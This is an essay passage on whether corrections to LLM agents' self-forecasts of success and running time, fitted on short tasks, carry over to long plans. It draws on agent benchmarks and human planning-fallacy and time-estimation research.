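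In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a language model read the logs of 95 failed runs and identify the first fault in each. The median first fault came 18% of the way through the run. The risk of a fault could be high at the start and fall later, but a constant risk would give the same median if runs contained nearly four faults on average. We can't tell which is right without data from the successful runs. In 72% of the failed runs, the log contained evidence against the mistake before the run ended, but the agents usually didn't act on it.

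Long plans also require an agent to remember more. When Mittal shortened the history that models could see without changing the number of steps, success fell faster as tasks got longer. An agent can see everything it has done during a bug fix, but over six months it would have to work from summaries of most of its work, and its results on bug fixes don't test how well it does that.

### How forecasts change with length

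A company also needs to know whether an agent lowers its forecasts as tasks get longer, and by how much. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 gave estimates that were too low for Kanke's small experiments and too high for the engineering jobs in OWE-Bench. This would fit estimates that rise relative to actual results as tasks get longer. But the agents predicted the experiments in advance and judged the engineering jobs afterwards, and the two kinds of work have little in common, so the difference may have nothing to do with length.

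Existing data could give a better answer. Annotators had rated how long a developer would need for each task in SWE-bench Verified, and Barkan and colleagues collected agents' forecasts for 499 of the 500 tasks. Grouping the forecasts by those ratings would show predicted and actual success for tasks ranging from under 15 minutes to over an hour. The longest group has only 45 tasks, so its success rate would have a margin of error of about 15 points, which is still small enough to detect a change as large as the one in the robot tests.

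More is known about forecasts of running time. In a preliminary study of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko divided tasks into four groups by how long the agents took, and found that the forecasts were less inflated for longer tasks. Sorting by actual running time can create this pattern by itself, so the result doesn't necessarily mean that agents are better at forecasting long tasks. For example, if an agent forecasts 15 minutes for every task, its forecast will be five times the actual time on a 3-minute task, correct on a 15-minute task, and a quarter of the actual time on a one-hour task.

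Sorting the tasks by forecast would be more useful for planning, since the forecast is all a company has at the start. The company could then see how long the work took when the agent had forecast an hour.

In the main AgentTime experiment, the compression exponents were below 1 for Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol and above 1 for GPT-6 Astra, which suggests that the effect of length differs between agents. This difference is tentative because the intervals for Sol and Astra both include 1. If the difference is real, a length correction learned from Fable's forecasts would make Astra's forecasts worse.

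### Testing a correction on longer tasks

Researchers could test whether short tasks are a good proxy for longer ones by fitting a correction to agents' estimates on short tasks and checking how well it predicts the error on longer ones.

1. They collect tasks of one kind at several lengths, such as 15 minutes, 1 hour, 4 hours and 16 hours of human time, and fix these lengths before any agent attempts the tasks.
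2. An agent forecasts its chance of success on every task, and a fresh session attempts each one.
3. One group of researchers sees only the results for the two shortest lengths and uses them to predict the gap at the other two.
4. They write their predictions down and then compare them with the results.

To make the prediction, they need a rule for how the gap changes with length. A natural choice is to assume that both predicted and actual success follow logistic curves, like METR's. The ratio of predicted odds to actual odds then satisfies

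ln(predicted odds / actual odds) = a + b ln t,

where a and b are numbers fitted on the short tasks. If b is zero, the same correction to the odds works at every length. If b is positive, the agent becomes more overconfident as tasks get longer.

The next table gives an invented example. The actual odds of success halve every time the task doubles in length, while the agent's predicted odds halve only when the task becomes 16 times as long.

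| Human time | Actual success | Predicted success | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 80% | 81% | 1 point |
| 1 hour | 50% | 75% | 25 points |
| 4 hours | 20% | 68% | 48 points |
| 16 hours | 6% | 60% | 54 points |

On 15-minute tasks this agent looks almost perfectly calibrated. If a company tested it on one-hour tasks and subtracted 25 points from every forecast, the forecasts for 16-hour tasks would still be 29 points too high. The logistic rule would predict the gaps on longer tasks exactly, but only because the example follows that rule. Real agents may not follow it, especially if their success collapses suddenly, as it did on the hidden chains.

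Even if the rule were right, sampling error with 100 tasks at each of the two short lengths could put the projected success rate at 16 hours anywhere from about 1% to 22%. Using more tasks, or adding the four-hour tasks to the fit, would narrow this range, but extending the projection to 1,000 hours would widen it.

The correction should also have to beat three simpler methods. The first leaves the forecasts as they are, the second reuses the correction from one-hour tasks, and the third ignores the agent's estimates and gives every task the success rate projected for its length. If the third method does as well as the corrected forecasts, the agent's estimates add nothing to what the company could learn from the length of the plan.

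### Benchmark tasks and real plans

A correction that passed this test on benchmark tasks could still fail on a real plan. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's list of ways its original tasks differ from real work. Programs score the tasks automatically, which leaves less room for open-ended problems and value judgements. The agent doesn't have to coordinate or compete with other agents. Few tasks involve a scarce resource or severe consequences for a mistake. A product plan differs on all these points, since it involves colleagues, competitors, a budget and decisions that are hard to reverse.

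METR's November update included some tasks that depend more on judgement. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This kind of judgement matters throughout a product plan but is hardly needed to fix a bug with hidden tests.

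Differences like these probably lower the actual success rate, but they widen the overconfidence gap only if the agent doesn't lower its forecast by as much. An agent's forecasts might already account for real projects being messier than benchmarks, but researchers can find out whether they do only by collecting forecasts on real work.

The drop in actual success may be large. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares METR-style projections with data on how researchers at Google and OpenAI use agents. After Naam adjusted for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, agents succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The projected task lengths for that success rate were 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. Part of the difference may come from how people measure task length, because an expert in a field can finish some tasks up to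 ten times faster than the generally skilled programmers whose times METR used. The projections also come from a general index of model ability rather than from tests of the same agents on METR's tasks.

The kind of work can matter more than its length. At OpenAI, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks writing code for the systems that serve its models. That 54-point gap is about five times the gap in success rates between OpenAI's two- to four-hour tasks and its four- to eight-hour tasks. A company that sorted its past results only by length could therefore miss the main reason its next plan will be harder.

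Another difference is that MirrorCode's programs are open source, so models may have seen them during training. Early tests suggest that memory wasn't the main reason for the models' success, but the researchers can't rule out that it helped. An agent that recognises a program could rightly be confident about rebuilding it, and so look well calibrated. The same confidence might not be justified for a new product, which has no existing code to recognise.

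Companies could avoid several of these problems by testing forecasts on the work they already give to agents. If OpenAI's agents had to estimate their probability of success before each research task, the company could compare those forecasts with the results on real work that would take a person up to eight hours. Someone would have to judge the results that no program can score, preferably without seeing the forecasts. The researchers would also have to give agents some tasks at random, because they probably tend to keep the ones they expect an agent to fail.

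## What human estimates show about short and long work

Nobody can yet compare an agent's error on ten-minute tasks with its error on six-month plans, but people have estimated both short and long work, and researchers have recorded how long it took. People sometimes overestimate jobs that take a few minutes and usually underestimate those that take days or weeks. A correction learned on their shortest tasks could therefore make their longer forecasts worse. It is unclear how much of the shift from overestimating to underestimating is due to length itself.

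### The planning fallacy

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky used the term "planning fallacy" in 1979 for people's confidence that their own project will go to plan even though they know most similar projects have run late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, tested this on 37 psychology students finishing an honours thesis. An interviewer phoned each student and asked for three forecasts of when they would submit the thesis. The course coordinator recorded the actual dates.

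| Forecast | Mean predicted time | Mean actual time | Students who finished by then | Correlation with actual time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best guess | 33.9 days | 55.5 days | 30% | 0.77 |
| If everything went as well as possible | 27.4 days | 55.5 days | 11% | 0.73 |
| If everything went as badly as possible | 48.6 days | 55.5 days | 49% | 0.72 |

The mean times leave out four students who still hadn't submitted two semesters later, so they understate the delay.

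The students' forecasts were much too optimistic but still informative, because students who expected to take longer usually did. Recalibration works best on errors like this. Multiplying every best guess by 1.6 would have removed the average error. Asking students for a worst-case forecast also removed most of it, but individual students still typically missed by about 23 days.

In two further studies, students also stated how certain they were of finishing by their predicted date. This is the same kind of plan estimate that researchers now collect from agents, so we can calculate an overconfidence gap.

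| Projects | Mean certainty | Finished on time | Overconfidence gap | Predicted and actual time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School assignments, second study | 74% | 37% | 37 points | 5.8 and 10.7 days |
| Personal projects, second study | 70% | 43% | 27 points | 5.0 and 9.2 days |
| School assignments, third study | 84% | 44% | 40 points | 6.0 and 7.1 days |

The third study had the largest gap in probability but the smallest error in time. A project that finishes an hour late counts as a failure, just like one that finishes a month late, so many small delays can produce a large overconfidence gap. A company therefore can't work out an agent's error in probability from its error in days alone.

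In the third study, students thought aloud as they made their forecasts. About 71% of these thoughts concerned plans for the current project, 7% concerned past projects and 3% concerned problems that might arise. Students who finished on time did not mention the past significantly more often than the others. A later experiment gives stronger evidence that past experience helps, because the optimistic bias disappeared when Buehler and colleagues had students connect their past experience to the new forecast. Observers who predicted when someone else would finish overestimated the time.

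### Finishing dates and working time

These results don't show that the students underestimated the amount of work. *Backward planning* (Wiese, Buehler and Griffin, 2016) distinguishes the time people spend on a task from the date they finish it. The finishing date also depends on interruptions, other commitments and procrastination, and people tend to be more optimistic when they forecast it than when they forecast working time.

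The second study's findings on deadlines support this distinction. Students with a deadline had an average of 12.9 days to complete their assignments. They expected to finish in 5.9 days and took 11.0. Their actual finishing times correlated at 0.82 with the deadlines, but their predictions correlated at only 0.23. A student could have estimated the hours of work correctly and still finished five days later than predicted because they started late.

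An agent in a sandbox starts at once and has no other commitments, so its runtime is close to its working time. A six-month product plan has a finishing date, and could miss it even if an agent forecast the working time perfectly, because colleagues were busy or a supplier was slow.

### How the error changes with length

A 2005 review of studies of human time estimates contained 35 comparisons of estimated and actual duration, and people underestimated in 25. Forsyth and Burt (2006), in *The effect that rounding to prototypical values has on expected duration estimation*, sorted the comparisons by how long the tasks took.

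| Actual duration | Comparisons | Underestimated |
|---|---|---|
| Less than an hour | 18 | 10 (56%) |
| 2.4 to 16.8 hours | 4 | 3 (75%) |
| 1 to 55.5 days | 13 | 11 (85%) |

The groups contain 24 underestimates, one fewer than the total, so the count has a small error. The trend is also weaker than it looks. By Fisher's exact test, chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one between the shortest and longest groups about 13% of the time. Ten of the 18 short comparisons come from a single study, in which people overestimated seven of them. The longest comparison is Buehler and colleagues' thesis study, which measured finishing dates, so the kind of prediction changes along with the length.

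In experiments on short tasks, people overestimated how long the shortest ones take, but the task length at which this stopped varied between experiments. Roy and Christenfeld (2008), in *Effect of task length on remembered and predicted duration*, found that for tasks of 1 to 15 minutes, people overestimated those under 2 minutes and underestimated longer ones.

Forsyth and Burt had 40 students schedule and then carry out six office tasks, such as delivering letters and proofreading. The tasks took about three to seven minutes, and on average the students overestimated how long each of the six would take. In a second experiment with tasks designed to take 20 to 40 minutes, they overestimated four and underestimated two.

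Rounding explains part of this. In the first experiment, 73% of the estimates were round figures such as multiples of five minutes. Someone who expects a job to take three minutes is likely to write down five, because rounding down would give zero. This inflation adds up when people estimate several small jobs separately. For one set of three tasks, the separate estimates came to 8.9 minutes too much, or roughly 1.6 times too long. Students who gave a single estimate for the same three tasks were only 1.5 minutes too high. With the longer tasks, giving a single estimate for the whole set led students to underestimate the time.

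*The broad applicability of memory bias* (Roy, Christenfeld and McKenzie, 2005) offers another explanation, arguing that people underestimate future tasks because they remember past ones as shorter than they were. *Bias in memory predicts bias in estimation of future task duration* (Roy and Christenfeld, 2007) supports this with the finding that the underestimation disappeared when the task was new to people. Forsyth and Burt object that people often remember durations well, and that biased memories of individual events should produce more varied estimates than the round numbers their students gave.

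### How much of the pattern is a statistical artefact

In *Time Predictions*, Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen (2018) use the term "magnitude effect" for the greater underestimation of larger tasks, and show that it can easily appear by accident. Sorting results by actual time can create it, as with agents' runtimes, because a job that overruns through bad luck then counts as a large one. Sorting by forecast creates the opposite illusion, because random variation in the forecasts makes jobs with high forecasts look overestimated.

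As expected, a comparison of 13 studies found that the results depended on how each study measured task size. All seven that used actual time or cost found more underestimation on larger tasks, while those that used the forecast or budget found little or no underestimation of larger tasks.

Experiments avoid the problem because the researcher sets the size of the task in advance. In one, people predicted how long they would need to count stacks of paper and were more optimistic about the larger stacks. This effect therefore seems real for small tasks, but Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen say it is unknown whether the effect contributes to overruns on large projects.

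What counts as a long task also depends on what else people have been judging. In an experiment on time perception, people reproduced intervals of 494 to 847 milliseconds by pressing a key, and underestimated the longest. A week later, when the range was 847 to 1,200 milliseconds, they overestimated the 847-millisecond interval, which was now the shortest. This may help explain why studies disagree about where overestimates turn into underestimates. The pattern also need not be a mistake. A forecaster who is unsure about a task does well to move the estimate towards the average for similar tasks, which leads to underestimates for long tasks and overestimates for short ones.

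The wording of the question can reverse the pattern. *Productivity forecasts depend on whether you focus on work completed* (Fradera, 2011) describes research in which people estimated how much they would get done in a fixed time. They expected to be less productive over a long period than a short one. In an example from Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen, IT professionals given 20 hours expected to complete about 20% of a project, while those given 100 hours expected to complete 50%. The first estimate implies a total of 100 hours for the project, and the second implies 200.

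The wider literature doesn't support the general claim that people underestimate working time. *From Origami to Software Development* (Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen, 2012) reviewed forecasts of working time and, according to Silicon Canals, found mostly underestimates in engineering and management studies but not in psychology as a whole. The difference may come from longer projects or from incentives to give low estimates. Buehler and colleagues point out, for example, that the backers of a large construction project may understate its cost to win approval.

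### Whether agents err in the opposite direction

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found that their agents mostly overestimated their running time, and they contrast this with people's tendency to underestimate how long their own tasks will take. They cite the 1994 study of the planning fallacy, in which people predicted the dates they would finish projects that took days or weeks. The agents' median runtimes were between 6 and 13 minutes.

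The human evidence in that range is mixed. Forsyth and Burt's students overestimated their set of short tasks by a factor of about 1.6. That is more than the average overestimate for Claude Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra, but well below the factor of 3 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Roy and Christenfeld's participants, however, already underestimated tasks of more than two minutes. Agents may therefore differ from people, but the comparison with thesis students can't establish that. A fair test would give people and agents the same tasks and ask both to estimate their working time.

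### Confidence on hard and easy questions

Stated probabilities show a similar pattern. In the 1970s, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff had people choose between two answers to a question and estimate the probability, from 50% to 100%, that they had chosen correctly. People were most overconfident on hard questions and sometimes underconfident on easy ones. This pattern became known as the hard-easy effect.

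Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, argued that much of the effect is an artefact. Researchers usually measured difficulty by the same accuracy figure they used to calculate overconfidence. Suppose someone has a 70% chance of answering each question correctly and always says 70%. On sets of 20 questions, luck will often produce scores of 60% or 80%. A set with a score of 60% will look hard and show 10 points of overconfidence, while a set with a score of 80% will look easy and show 10 points of underconfidence, even though the person is perfectly calibrated.

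The limits of the scale create a similar bias. If the true chance is close to 50%, the lowest answer allowed, random errors mostly raise confidence, so the average is too high. When Juslin and colleagues controlled for both problems in a review of earlier studies, the effect almost disappeared.

Researchers who compare agents on easy short tasks and hard long ones can avoid the first problem by fixing the length of each task in advance, or by using one set of attempts to measure difficulty and another to measure the gap. The second problem is harder to avoid. If a plan has a 5% chance of success, a forecast can be at most 5 points too low but up to 95 points too high.

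A larger gap on long tasks therefore doesn't prove that length makes an agent a worse forecaster. To separate length from difficulty, researchers could compare short and long tasks on which the agent has the same success rate. But for a company deciding on a plan, a forecast that is 50 points too high does the same damage whatever the cause.

### Probability forecasts over decades

Tetlock and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, examined forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997. The experts estimated the chance that countries would acquire nuclear weapons and that national borders would change over the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Accuracy generally declined as the period got longer, but at different rates.

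Specialists did better than generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy fell faster on borders, where expertise had given no advantage over shorter periods. This is some evidence that skill at short range can persist, but two subjects are too few to establish a general rule, and even the shortest period was five years. The forecasters were also predicting world events, most of them unlikely, and were not carrying out plans of their own.

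The advantage also depended on the subject. An agent chosen because it predicts the results of short tasks well, such as bug fixes, may be no better than others at predicting what customers will buy.

### Estimates of real software work

In a 2025 trial, METR tested developers' forecasts of their own time (Becker, Rush et al., *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in codebases they knew well. For each task, the researchers decided at random whether the developer could use AI tools. The developers expected the tools to reduce their time by 24%, but the tools increased it by 19%.

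These figures measure the error in the expected effect of AI, not whether the developers' forecasts in hours were too long or too short. They show that the forecasts were more optimistic for work with AI than for work without it. If a task would take 100 minutes without AI, the developers in effect expected it to take 76 minutes with AI, and it took 119, about 1.6 times as long as expected. Doing the work barely corrected their belief, and afterwards they still thought AI had made them 20% faster. A change of tools can therefore introduce a new error into forecasts even when the forecaster and the kind of work stay the same.

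*Estimating AI Productivity Gains from Claude Conversations* (Tamkin and McCrory, Anthropic, November 2025) compares Claude's estimates with the time developers logged on completed software tickets. Claude was estimating how long the work would take the developers, so the comparison does not show how well Claude predicts its own running time. Its estimates followed the logged times somewhat less closely than the developers' own estimates did, but the developers knew much more about the projects.

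The estimates separated short jobs from long ones well, but they could do this and still all be too low. Using only completed tickets also leaves out work that developers abandoned.

### Applying the human record to agents

Suppose a company had tested people only on Forsyth and Burt's set of short office tasks and had learned to divide their estimates by 1.6. This correction would have lowered the thesis students' average forecast from 34 days to 21, when the actual average was 55.5. The actual time would then have been 2.6 times the forecast instead of 1.6 times. The tasks in the two studies differ in more than length, but bug fixes also differ from product plans in more than length.

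We can't conclude from this that agents will also switch from overestimating short jobs to underestimating long ones. Many of the likely causes are specific to how people work. Students put off starting and fit their work around deadlines, and they may misremember how long earlier assignments took. An agent in a fresh session has no memory of its earlier runs and starts as soon as it receives the task. It may have learned some human habits from text, such as giving round numbers and optimistic schedules, but it could also make errors that people don't. Its error on long plans could be smaller or larger than people's, or in the opposite direction.
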